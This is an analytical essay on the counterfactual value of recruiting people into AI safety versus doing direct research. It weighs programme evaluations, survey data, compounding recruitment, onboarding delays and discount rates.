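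Some recruits would also have done good outside AI safety. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* doubted that someone with long experience in public health, or in feeding the homeless, should switch. Another commenter knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk, but two cases don't show that such switches usually do more good. Since c covers only entry into AI safety, a recruiter has to subtract the value of the abandoned career separately.

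### Recruits who arrive sooner

It is often more realistic to assume that a recruiter changes when someone enters the field rather than whether they do. Suppose Maya would have entered at 27, but Ruth's course brings her in at 25. If Maya retires at 65 either way, she works for 40 years instead of 38, so Ruth has added two years of work. If recruiting Maya took Ruth two years and the two are equally productive, M is 2/2, or 1, and Ruth might as well have stayed in research. This ignores the time both of them need to become useful in a new job.

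Ruth will rarely know which kind of recruit she has. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that Maya would never have entered the field and a 90% chance that Maya would have entered it two years later. The expected gain is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2, or 5.8 years. The 10% chance of adding a whole career accounts for 4 of those years, so the estimate depends mostly on that probability, which is the number Ruth is least able to check. If only the next ten years of research matter, the gain is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8 years, and most of it comes from the earlier start.

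Many people say the help they received sped up their entry into the field. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that knowing people at Oxford who thought about AI safety led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. 80,000 Hours has modelled its own work in this way. In a 2018 comment on *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018), a staff member wrote that the organisation most often assumed the person would otherwise have made the same career change 0.5 to 4 years later.

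### The BlueDot calculation

80,000 Hours uses a different model when it argues for field-building in 2026. It estimates that BlueDot Impact is responsible for nearly 100 careers. BlueDot has reached at least 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety, and 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field. That is about 14 careers for each member of BlueDot's seven-person team.

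80,000 Hours gives no evidence for the 10%. It introduces the figure with "even if", as a deliberately modest assumption. A footnote mentions some things the sum leaves out, such as alumni who will take roles later, alumni who will leave the field, and the work of course facilitators who are not on the staff. 80,000 Hours still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. The result is proportional to the assumed effect:

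| Assumed effect on each of 1,000 people | Careers added | Careers per team member |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 3 |
| 10% | 100 | 14 |
| 30% | 300 | 43 |

BlueDot has existed since 2021, so each team member has given it about five years at most. If recruits stay in the field for decades, even three of them are worth far more than five years of direct work. If they stay for two years, three recruits add six years, barely more than the team member gave up, and the facilitators' time could offset that difference.

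80,000 Hours' 10% figure is also more modest than it sounds. The factor c applies to everyone the recruiter tries to bring in, including the 6,000 who did not take a role, so 100 careers from 7,000 people gives a c of about 1.4%. The figure therefore requires only that BlueDot raised the average student's chance of joining by about 1.4 percentage points.

On the other hand, a course can have many alumni in the field without having brought them there. In October 2026 BlueDot Impact published an interview that put the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at two to three thousand. If that count and 80,000 Hours' count cover the same kinds of job, between a third and a half of the field has taken a BlueDot course. The course has become a common way to prepare for an AI safety career, and many students had presumably chosen that career before they enrolled.

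BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment offers some direct evidence. It accepted 342 people, of whom 18 were already working on AI safety. A survey and a search of participants' online profiles found 123 working on it by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot's staff judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. If none of the 20 would have entered otherwise, the course converted about 6% of the people it accepted, and these converts made up about 16% of the alumni working in the field. On this evidence, 10% is a reasonable guess.

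The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Applicants have a reason to claim interest in a career they are unsure about, so some of the 85 may have been converts too. But interest in AI surged between 2022 and 2024, which might have led some of the 20 into the field even without the course. BlueDot could have estimated at least roughly how many people would have entered anyway by also looking up the careers of the hundred or so applicants it turned away.

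### What people in the field say influenced them

Surveys of people already in the field produce much larger numbers. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism conferences EA Global and EAGx (12%).

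Bergal gives several reasons for caution. Coefficient Giving found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. They knew Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have reminded them of programmes it had funded. Their answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

Even a representative survey of this kind could not measure c, because it leaves out people the programmes reached who did not enter the field. Eighty-two respondents named a university group. Suppose the groups had reached 2,000 students in all. Then c is about 4% if none of the 82 would have entered the field without a group, but 1% if 62 would have. The respondents could give the same answers in both cases, since a group can be a major influence on someone who was going to enter the field anyway.

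Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran an earlier survey in 2020 that had a better response rate but the same gap. It invited 242 people whose careers it or its advisers considered especially promising, and 217 replied. Each was paid $200 for filling in the questionnaire, which took two to three hours. Some of the advisers who suggested names worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, acknowledges that the result is "primarily data about success stories" and contains very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away.

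In the 2020 survey, such answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents worked from a list of 34 possible influences, but 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. About a fifth of a sample of 50 respondents picked an influence from the list over one they had earlier put among their top four. Open Philanthropy suspected that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it. The unprompted figures from 2023 are therefore more credible than answers to a list would have been. In 2020, though, about half of the unprompted answers had no clear link to effective altruism or related communities. They included things like a supportive family or an open mind, which a recruiter cannot take credit for.

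### Following participants afterwards

A better method is to follow up everyone who took part in a programme. At AI Safety Camp, teams of newcomers work on a research project for a few weeks with a mentor. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, traced 101 participants from three camps. Twenty-one of them (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting their camp project and work that followed from it. Eight of these (7.9% of all participants) also had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so the camp had plausibly redirected their careers.

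They also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp converted none of those who did not reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin considered the 7.9% more reasonable and settled on a range of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

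The 1.6% is a minimum only if all four people were right about themselves, and someone who found the camp pivotal might still have entered the field by another route. The 7.9% is imprecise because it represents only eight of 101 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Excluding experienced researchers is also a rough test, because a machine learning researcher may need a push to change subject, while a novice who applies to a safety camp may already have decided to enter the field.

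AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the study from Arb Research, whose directors had both attended the camp. Holton, who did the research, had expected nearly all participants to be entering the field already and was surprised to find several who had clearly changed direction. If Ruth could match the camp's estimated rate, teaching 20 students would add one or two people to the field. She may not match it, because people who apply to spend weeks on a research project are not typical students.

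MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes, but its figures are of little help in estimating c. In one survey, 78% of the alumni who replied thought it possible or probable that they would not have produced their publication without the programme. Thomas-Walters, who evaluates programmes professionally, points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that this figure combines two very different answers and that only 46% of alumni responded. Thomas-Walters found it more striking that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are the most likely to have found another way in, so a programme that selects them may be credited with what their motivation would have achieved anyway.

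c measures a change, but programmes usually report where their alumni end up. Suppose a fellowship raises a keen student's chance of entering the field from 80% to 85%, and a lukewarm student's from 2% to 12%. The fellowship has twice as much effect on the lukewarm student, but a programme that wants a high placement rate will choose the keen one.

Ryan Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not aim for every placement to be counterfactual. In the survey Kidd cited, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. If speed is the goal, the time saved is the right measure of MATS. Saving even a few months per fellow can be worthwhile when the fellows are strong, but it is much less than adding a whole career per fellow.

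A 2025 survey drew 123 replies. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact, since engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to answer. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a fellow more useful wherever they work. A stronger CV or a reference may only put a fellow ahead of another applicant for the same job, although it also helps employers choose well.

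### The missing comparison group

Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Every programme that discussed its counterfactual effect relied on what participants said about themselves. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

Most of these programmes score their applicants and accept those above some cut-off, so they could use records they already have to compare people who just got in with people who just missed. The two groups are probably about equally able and keen, so a large difference in what they do next is likely to come from the programme. This is the idea behind a regression discontinuity design, which Thomas-Walters recommends. A programme would look up both groups 18 months after its decision and count how many work full-time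 on AI safety. If 70% of those who just got in do so, and 60% of those who just missed, c is about 10% for people near the cut-off. The programme could truthfully advertise a 70% placement rate, although that is seven times its actual effect.

With 60 people in each group, however, that ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Detecting it reliably would take several hundred people in each group. Few programmes have cohorts that large, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data across programmes. One commenter proposed that MATS run a randomised trial instead, admitting some strong applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that weaker fellows would waste the time of scarce mentors. The retrospective comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't change who is admitted. ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, says it aims to follow up rejected applicants from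 its next cohort.

A near-miss study would cover only applicants close to the cut-off, but a few exceptional fellows may account for much of a programme's value. Their c could be lower, because other programmes and employers want them too. An applicant who just misses one fellowship may also be accepted by another. The study would then measure what one programme adds while the others are running, which can be close to nothing even if the programmes together bring many people into the field.

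### When several programmes claim the same person

Kidd's career shows how several programmes can reach the same person. Before helping to lead MATS, Kidd co-organised an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, completed the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, took part in MATS's pilot programme and flew to Berkeley for a workshop on AI risk. All four could reasonably count Kidd as a success. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Kidd put the university group first.

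Many recruits probably go through more than one programme. Chris Clay examined more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and says it was "the primary mediator" for a very large fraction of them. Others may have helped them too. Kairos supports university groups and runs SPAR, a remote mentoring programme, and people at that stage often take courses or fellowships elsewhere.

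Joey explains the danger with an example about donations. Four organisations each spend $500 to attract the same donor, who gives $1,000. Each reports raising two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

One reply, *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, holds that each organisation's claim can be correct, but that it is a mistake to add the claims up. Suppose a student will enter the field only if she attends a reading group, a course and a fellowship. If any one of the three were missing, the field would lose her career, so each has a counterfactual impact of one career. If all three were missing, the field would still lose one career, not three.

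The error can go the other way. Suppose any one of the three would have been enough to bring her into the field. Removing just one, such as the reading group, would then change nothing, because the others would still have brought her in. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though she would not have entered the field without any of them. This case becomes more likely as more programmes compete for the same students.

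Some commenters on both posts prefer to divide the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each programme contributes when it is added, over every possible order of adding them. The shares always add up to the total, and in both examples each programme gets a third of a career. But if Ruth is deciding whether to run the reading group, she needs to know what would happen without it, and she can't learn this from her share of the credit. Her group adds a whole career in the first example and nothing in the second, so the two cases call for opposite decisions.

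A funder who pays for all three programmes should judge them together. Suppose each uses a year of staff time, all three are necessary, and the recruit adds two years of research. Each programme appears to have turned one year into two, but the funder has paid for three years of staff time and got two years of research. Organisations use rules of thumb to limit this double counting. The 80,000 Hours employee who commented on Joey's post said that 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. Giving What We Can tells its partners how much they may claim for each new pledge.

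### Who would have filled the job

Even a recruit who enters the field only because of Ruth can add little to it. According to Thomas-Walters, a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have taken the role. Checking the second condition requires asking employers, and none of the 17 programmes has published anything on it. The closest thing Thomas-Walters found was a note from 80,000 Hours about 15 people it had suggested to employers, who had not otherwise been considering them and then hired them.

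The same test applies to Ruth's research post. If the runner-up for her post would produce eight results to her ten, as before, the field loses only a fifth of her output when she leaves. If she recruits someone as good as she is, who takes a similar post from a similar runner-up, that recruit also adds only a fifth of what they produce. The top and bottom of the formula both shrink to a fifth, so M stays at 19 in Wage's case. Discounting only the recruit would reduce M to 3.8, and discounting only Ruth would raise it to 95.

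The two discounts cancel only if Ruth and her recruit are equally hard to replace. Most recruits start in junior posts, where competition is strong. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. Experienced researchers are much scarcer. If the runner-up for a junior post would do 95% as well as the recruit, and Ruth's replacement would do half as well as Ruth, M falls from 19 to 1.9.

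Most of this discount does not apply to recruits who create new posts, such as founders and researchers who bring in money that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety. Holton and Yagudin note that when a government or a company pays a new researcher's salary, the charity that trained them gets the later research for free. Where the same few foundations pay for both training and research, new researchers compete with existing ones for grants, so a recruiter can bring in more people without much more research getting done.

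## Counting the people whom recruits recruit

A student who enters the field because of Ruth may later bring in a friend, who may bring in somebody else. The compounding factor, k, adds these later arrivals to her total. Let r be the average number of further people each recruit brings in, counting only those who would otherwise have stayed out and who are about as productive as the recruit. Ruth's one recruit brings in r people, those people bring in r² more, and so on:

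k = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

Multiplying both sides by r gives the same series without its first term, so rk = k − 1. Rearranging gives k = 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1.

| r | k | k if r is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 |

A small error in r barely changes the total when r is low, but can double it when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, each generation is at least as large as the one before it, and the sum has no limit. Growth then continues until saturation, when few people who could be persuaded remain.

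When k is large, most of it comes from later generations of recruits. With r at 0.9, the first recruit and the next two generations add up to 2.71 people, about a quarter of the eventual 10. If each generation takes four years to bring in the next, the rest arrive at least 12 years after the first recruit. With r at 0.2, the same three generations make up 1.24 of the eventual 1.25.

The formula also ignores the time recruits spend recruiting, which they could have spent on research. If everyone in the chain spends a share s of their working time on recruiting, each does 1 − s of a career's direct work, and k becomes (1 − s)/(1 − r). If each recruit spends a fifth of their time bringing in 0.2 people, their recruiting adds nothing overall, because 0.8/0.8 is 1. Recruiting by recruits is a gain only if r is larger than s. A few conversations with a friend easily meet this condition because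 they take so little time, but a weekly reading group that recruits nobody does not.

### How large r might be

Nobody has measured r well for AI safety. Marketers do the same calculation for customers who pass an advertisement on to friends. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Harvard Business Review, 2007) estimates that N first viewers lead to a total of about N ÷ (1 − R) viewers, where R is the number of new viewers each one brings in. These chains tend to be short online, even though sharing takes seconds. *This Post Won't Go Viral* (Messy Matters) reports that, across six settings, only 1 to 6% of adoptions happened more than one step away from someone who had started independently. If r were the same at every step, that share would equal r², so r would be between 0.1 and 0.24, and k between 1.1 and 1.3. Someone who has given up a career in finance for AI safety is probably more eager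 to persuade friends than someone who has enjoyed a video, but is also asking far more of them.

The field's growth rate puts a loose upper limit on r, the number of people each member brings in. A field of 100 people that grows by 20% a year gains 20 people a year. If existing members were responsible for all 20, and people stayed for ten years, r would be about 2, and k would be limited only by the supply of people left to recruit. If nine in ten newcomers came because of news about AI instead, r would be 0.2 and k would be 1.25. The growth rate is the same in both cases, so a recruiter cannot use it to work out which is closer to the truth.

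An average r can mislead a recruiter too. If one recruit in ten becomes a full-time organiser who brings in five people, and the other nine do research and bring in nobody, the average r is 0.5 and k is 2. But a recruiter whose students all become researchers has a k of 1.

Luck makes r even harder to measure. If r is 0.9 and people bring in others independently and at random, about 41% of recruits bring in nobody, while a few start very long chains. Each recruit leads to an average total of 10 people, counting the recruit, with a standard deviation of 30. A programme that traced 100 alumni and everyone recruited through them could easily find an average of 7 or 13 by chance.

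Training many researchers also does little to enlarge a field with a fixed number of posts. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) reports that the average engineering professor trains 8.1 PhD graduates over a 20-year career. If the number of permanent posts stays constant, each professor can have only one successor, so about one graduate in eight gets a post. The others may do valuable work in industry or government, but they do not make the faculty larger.

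AI safety has more room to grow than engineering faculties, but its places are also limited. Kidd reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to MATS have grown much faster than the number of working researchers. If money and supervision limit that number, many of the people whom recruits persuade will compete for the same places. A recruit who persuades two friends might then add only a small fraction of a researcher to the field.

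### Tomasik's reply to Wage

Wage thought recruits were worth far more if they arrived sooner. Tomasik restated this as a rate of return. If it takes N years to recruit another person like yourself, activism appears to have the same annual return as an investment that doubles in N years. With Wage's figure of two years, that is about 41% a year. But investments can grow that fast only for a while, and Tomasik argued that the same is true of movements.

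In Tomasik's example, wealth over 23 periods is 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then 50 for each of the remaining 15, for a total of 884. Starting one step ahead removes the 1 from the beginning and adds a 50 at the end, which raises the total to 933, a gain of 49, or 5.5%. Someone who saw only the first few periods, when the head start nearly doubles wealth, might expect a gain of almost 100%. Tomasik then applied the same reasoning to movements. If a movement would reach its full size anyway, an early start only makes the same growth happen sooner.

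Tomasik made an exception for a deadline that arrives before growth levels off, namely the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. AGI might lock in whatever values it has when people create it, in which case later efforts to shape those values would have little effect. The table treats Tomasik's series as the size of a movement and, for several deadlines, gives both the total up to the deadline and the movement's size at the deadline.

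| Deadline after period | Total without head start | Total with head start | Gain in total | Gain in size at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 51 | 82% | 71% |
| 8 | 134 | 183 | 37% | 9% |
| 12 | 334 | 383 | 15% | 0% |
| 23 | 884 | 933 | 5.5% | 0% |

Tomasik assumed that influence over AGI depends on how much support a movement has when AGI arrives. On that measure, the head start is worth a lot after five periods and nothing after twelve. For AI safety, total support over time may be the better measure because research accumulates, and on that measure the head start loses its value more slowly. On either measure, Wage's argument for haste is strongest if AGI arrives while the field is still growing rapidly.

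Tomasik also tested Wage's reasoning by applying it to activists in the 1970s. In a movement growing by 50% a year, one person's work in 1975 would have been worth 58 times as much as the same work in 1985, and 191,751 times as much as in 2005. Tomasik found it hard to believe that one activist of that generation mattered as much as almost 200,000 of the next. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the modern animal rights movement, might be a rare exception, but Tomasik presumed the movement would have emerged without Singer, perhaps a few years later or slightly smaller.

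Tomasik's series never falls, so it may still overstate the value of recruiting. Most past movements have shrunk or disappeared, some because they won and others because people lost interest, so starting early may only make a movement peak sooner. But the series may also understate the value of recruiting, because it leaves out the possibility that the movement would never grow without early advocates. Tomasik accepts that activism can decide which future comes about in such a case, and denies only that doing it this year is much better than doing it next year.

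Toby Ord commented on Wage's post that how much haste matters depends on how quickly the supply of willing people runs out. If only four people in the world would ever be interested, you might be able to convince all of them just as well later as early on.

### Whether growth has levelled off

Nine years after Wage's post, Ryan Carey looked back on it in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*. The effective altruism movement had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010, but by only about 10% a year in 2018–2020. Carey took this as evidence that a movement's growth levels off once its ideas have reached the people susceptible to them, and reported similar patterns in AI safety. (Carey's other complaint, that recruits hold on to the ideas they arrived with, concerns what they work on.)

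AI safety has not levelled off since then, judging by the growth rates of 21 to 30% a year in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and the new count was 604, although it also included organisations that the earlier one had missed. The growth in non-technical staff does fit Carey's account, because it was roughly linear, meaning that the field added a similar number each year. If recruits were steadily bringing in more recruits, the yearly additions should have grown.

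The wider effective altruism movement has not grown steadily either. Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. It then grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5 to 10%, according to *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026). These figures cover only people who used the centre's programmes, and some of the newcomers may already have been effective altruists.

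A movement that had reached everyone susceptible would probably not speed up again. The most likely explanation for AI safety's faster growth is that the pool of susceptible people grew as advances in AI made the risks easier to take seriously. Carey therefore probably concluded too soon that AI safety was saturated. But growth caused by outside events is not evidence that recruits recruit many others, so the field's recent growth does not support a high k.

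Carey's observation about personal returns has held up better. Your best friends are much easier to recruit than your other friends. Friends of friends are harder still, as is anyone once you have left university. The people who did the most good because of Carey, or alongside Carey, were a couple of close friends from high school and some from a local group of LessWrong readers. Carey's later recruiting also made a difference, but seemed less valuable than Carey's direct work. Zander Redwood, another commenter on Wage's post, had expected returns to fall for the whole movement too, because its first members were unusually enthusiastic and came largely from elite universities.

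If each further person is harder to persuade, r can stay low however hard recruits try. Suppose a recruit has a 20% chance of persuading their closest friend, a 10% chance with the next, then 5%, halving each time. The expected number of people they recruit, r, never reaches 0.4, so k stays below 1.67. The first two friends account for three-quarters of that 0.4.

Each recruit has close friends of their own, so recruits may be able to persuade people their recruiter could not. But members of the same university group often have the same friends, and if two recruits would each have persuaded the same person, that person should be counted only once. A recruit from a university or profession with few people in AI safety may therefore have a higher r than an equally persuasive one from Berkeley.

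### Why a group that only recruits will recruit badly

Ord defended the main idea in Wage's post but doubted how far anyone could take it. He called it "pretty solid and uncontroversial" that when a movement is starting, building it could easily be the most important work.

But Ord thought that a group whose members only recruited would have little sustained growth, even if it promised to start its real work later. Outsiders have little reason to join an organisation that has done nothing except gain members. The recruiting share, s, therefore affects r as well as the amount of research people do. As s rises from zero, r probably rises at first, but as s approaches 1, the group does less and less of the work that could attract recruits.

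If everyone in a chain of recruits spent half their time on direct work, as Ord tentatively suggested for organisations, k would be 0.5/(1 − r), and r would have to exceed 0.5 for the chain to do more research than a single recruit who never recruited. The evidence from online sharing suggests that this would be hard to achieve. Spending half the time recruiting may be sensible for a young organisation that is good at persuasion, but it is probably too much for the average researcher.

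### Cotton-Barratt's model of awareness and inclination

Tomasik took the movement's final size as given. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt also considered how recruiting could change it. The model charts everyone on two axes, awareness and inclination. Awareness is how much a person knows about the movement, and inclination is how favourably they regard it, or would if they knew more. The movement consists of people who are high on both. As others learn about it, some become more favourable or more hostile.

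Cotton-Barratt described four ways a movement's growth can end. In saturation, enough people are already doing the useful work. In collapse, people turn against the movement or lose interest, as happened with Marxism. In controversy, almost everyone knows about the movement but many do not support it, as with abortion. In acceptance, nearly everyone agrees, as with removing lead from consumer products. The saturation that limits r is a different kind, which one reader of Cotton-Barratt pointed out. Growth can also stop because the movement has run out of people it can efficiently reach, even if plenty of work remains.

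If the final size is fixed, an extra recruit only makes the movement reach it sooner. Cotton-Barratt calculates the value like this:

Benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people grows by 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by one day, which is worth a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 250 years of one person's work. Each recruit is thus worth about 25 years. That figure would be about 2.5 years if the movement stopped at 20,000 people, and about 2,500 years if it reached 10 million.

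The table applies the same calculation to AI safety, assuming a field of 1,100 people that adds 275 a year (25% growth). The last column compares the result with the ten years of work a recruit would personally do.

| Eventual size of the field | Years of work added per recruit | k for a ten-year recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 360 | 36 |

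k is below 1 in the first two rows, which is impossible under the simple formula. When a field is close to its limit, a recruit mostly takes a place that somebody else would have filled a little later. A recruiter who has already allowed for this in c, the counterfactual share, should not subtract it again here.

Nobody knows how large the AI safety field will become. A commenter on McAleese's count compared it with the Human Genome Project, which involved around 3,000 researchers, and Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, which involved around 2,000. These figures came from a chatbot with web search. They suggest how many people a hard problem might need, but the number who will join AI safety may be quite different. Another commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

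Cotton-Barratt's estimates for effective altruism show how unreliable such guesses can be. In 2015 the movement had perhaps 3,000 people, and the median guess for its eventual size was a million, with a one in ten chance of 50 million or more. These figures made a new member worth about $300,000 of direct work, or 60 years of an average member's contribution. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head". Ten years later, the Centre for Effective Altruism counted about 58,000 people who had taken at least one step to explore the movement through its programmes, and 4,900 who were starting to act substantially on its principles. The movement may still reach a million, but most of the $300,000 came from scenarios in which it became enormous.

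Cotton-Barratt also assumed that a movement's own members cause most of its growth. If new technology or political events cause it instead, an extra member today has a much smaller long-term effect. This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI safety, because progress in AI probably draws in many newcomers. Persuading people who were already about to join also uses up a supply that others then have to replace, and Cotton-Barratt would discount such recruits by up to a factor of ten.

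Recruiting can make a movement smaller. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 that is heading for a million, and a controversial stunt that attracts 300 people but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever join. At the movement's present size, 1% is 100 people, fewer than the stunt attracts. If the damage lasts, though, the movement will lose 10,000 people at its full size, and twenty years after growth levels off, the stunt will have prevented more than twice as much work as it created. Cotton-Barratt therefore often preferred advocacy, which improves people's opinion of a movement, to publicity, which only makes more people aware of it.

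The gap between a movement's current and eventual size is widest when it is young, so Cotton-Barratt put most weight on growth in young movements and usually preferred direct work in mature ones. In AI safety, one more recruit could be worth anywhere from 1.5 to 360 years of work, so either growth or direct work could be the better choice.

Even for young fields, Cotton-Barratt did not always recommend recruiting over research. Work on existential risk lacked the well-tested methods that global poverty charities could already show newcomers, and this lack of credible work limited the attention it could attract. One of the best ways to recruit was therefore to do research that clearly helped, even if other research would have had a larger immediate effect. AI safety has far more to show newcomers than it did in 2015, so one more paper probably attracts fewer people now. Any students who enter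 the field because of Ruth's papers still count towards the value of her research, and she would lose them if she left research to recruit.

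## The delay before recruits do useful work

Wage's recruit is fully productive from the day the recruiter's two years end. Real recruits take longer to become fully productive, and each month of delay reduces their working time, W, by a month. The loss is small over a 40-year career. But if AI systems take over most research within a few years, the delay may matter more than any other factor in the formula.

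### Learning two jobs instead of one

Suppose Ruth recruits for one year instead of two and persuades a student who is about to graduate. The table gives a plausible schedule, though the lengths are assumptions.

| Stage | Months it takes | Months since Ruth started |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth learns to recruit and prepares her course | 4 | 4 |
| The student takes the course and decides to enter the field | 8 | 12 |
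| The student trains, for example in a fellowship | 6 | 18 |
| The student finds a job | 6 | 24 |
| The student becomes fully productive | 12 | 36 |

An undergraduate with two years left at university would take longer, while an experienced engineer might skip most of the training.

A newcomer has to learn a job either way, but recruiting takes longer to produce any research, because the newcomer has to learn to recruit and then the person they recruit has to learn to do research. Ruth loses even more than a newcomer would, because she already knows her research job and would be productive from the first day if she stayed.

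New staff also take up their colleagues' time, often that of experienced supervisors, who are scarce in AI safety. In some roles it takes only days before recruits' work is worth more than the time they take up, and in others it takes a year or more. W doesn't include this time, so a careful estimate has to subtract its value from the value of what the recruit produces.

### How long people have taken

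In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reported that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. Bergal excluded much younger people, such as high-school students, but another commenter said that even they sometimes start that quickly. Buck Shlegeris told Bergal that the field is somewhat better off every year because of capacity-building done that year or the year before, which also suggests a short delay.

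The personal accounts Bergal collected vary much more. Max Nadeau, a Harvard student, went to a small workshop in 2022 and left with an offer to help teach Redwood's machine learning bootcamp and three weeks to learn the material. This led to an internship at Redwood. Neel Nanda had a call with 80,000 Hours in the second year of a three-year degree, finished the degree, and then spent a year on three internships before taking a job at Anthropic. Nanda called the first internship "kind of useless impact wise". Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in the first week of university in 2015 and started doing AI safety research in 2022.

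These accounts can all be accurate, because the delay depends on when counting starts. A university group may meet a student years before a fellowship does, so the fellowship appears to work faster even if both helped equally. "Useful" is also a lower standard than "as productive as Ruth". Part of a long delay can be worthwhile, because longer training lowers W but may raise q. Hobbhahn spent much of those seven years studying machine learning in preparation for safety work, and went on to found Apollo Research.

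### The research discount rate

W also depends on the research discount rate, which is the percentage of its value that a year of research loses if it is done a year later. At 10%, a year of work that starts one year from now is worth 0.9 of a year that starts today, and one that starts two years from now is worth 0.81.

There are two main reasons to use a positive discount rate. Early research in a young field influences what later researchers work on, and fewer people would have done it anyway. Later research may also come too late to matter. If there is a constant 10% chance each year that human research stops mattering, later years lose value as they would with a 10% discount rate. But later researchers will have better tools and can study more advanced AI systems. Someone who thinks this outweighs everything else should use a negative rate, so that later work counts for more.

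The table recalculates Wage's case, in which the recruiter gives up two years of research and recruits one equally good researcher. It compares a recruit who starts at once with one who starts three years later. Both stop work 40 years after the recruiter began.

| Research discount rate | M if the recruit starts at once | M after a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 17.5 |
| 5% | 7.9 | 6.6 |
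| 10% | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

At a 20% discount rate, the delay alone makes research the better choice, even on Wage's generous assumptions about the recruit. Discounting reduces the value of the recruit's whole career but hardly affects the two years of research Ruth gives up, because she would have done that research immediately.

### Ord's case for recruiting early

The best-known argument about when to recruit is in Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His reason for delaying work is "nearsightedness", which means that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her part anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014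 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

Ord also gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early. Course setting, or working out what to aim for, is more valuable before people have gone a long way in the wrong direction. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree, brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner. Growth increases the amount of work people can do later. One of Ord's main examples was movement building, where an extra hour early on "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. The last reason is serial depth: some research has to go through many stages in order, so a hundred people with one year each may not get as far as ten people with ten years each. Ord was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough.

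Recruits have an advantage over research here. Unlike a finished paper, a recruit can move to another problem if the first turns out to be the wrong one. Ord therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that. Some early research would still be worth doing to find out whether a risk was credible and, as Cotton-Barratt also argued, to help the field grow.

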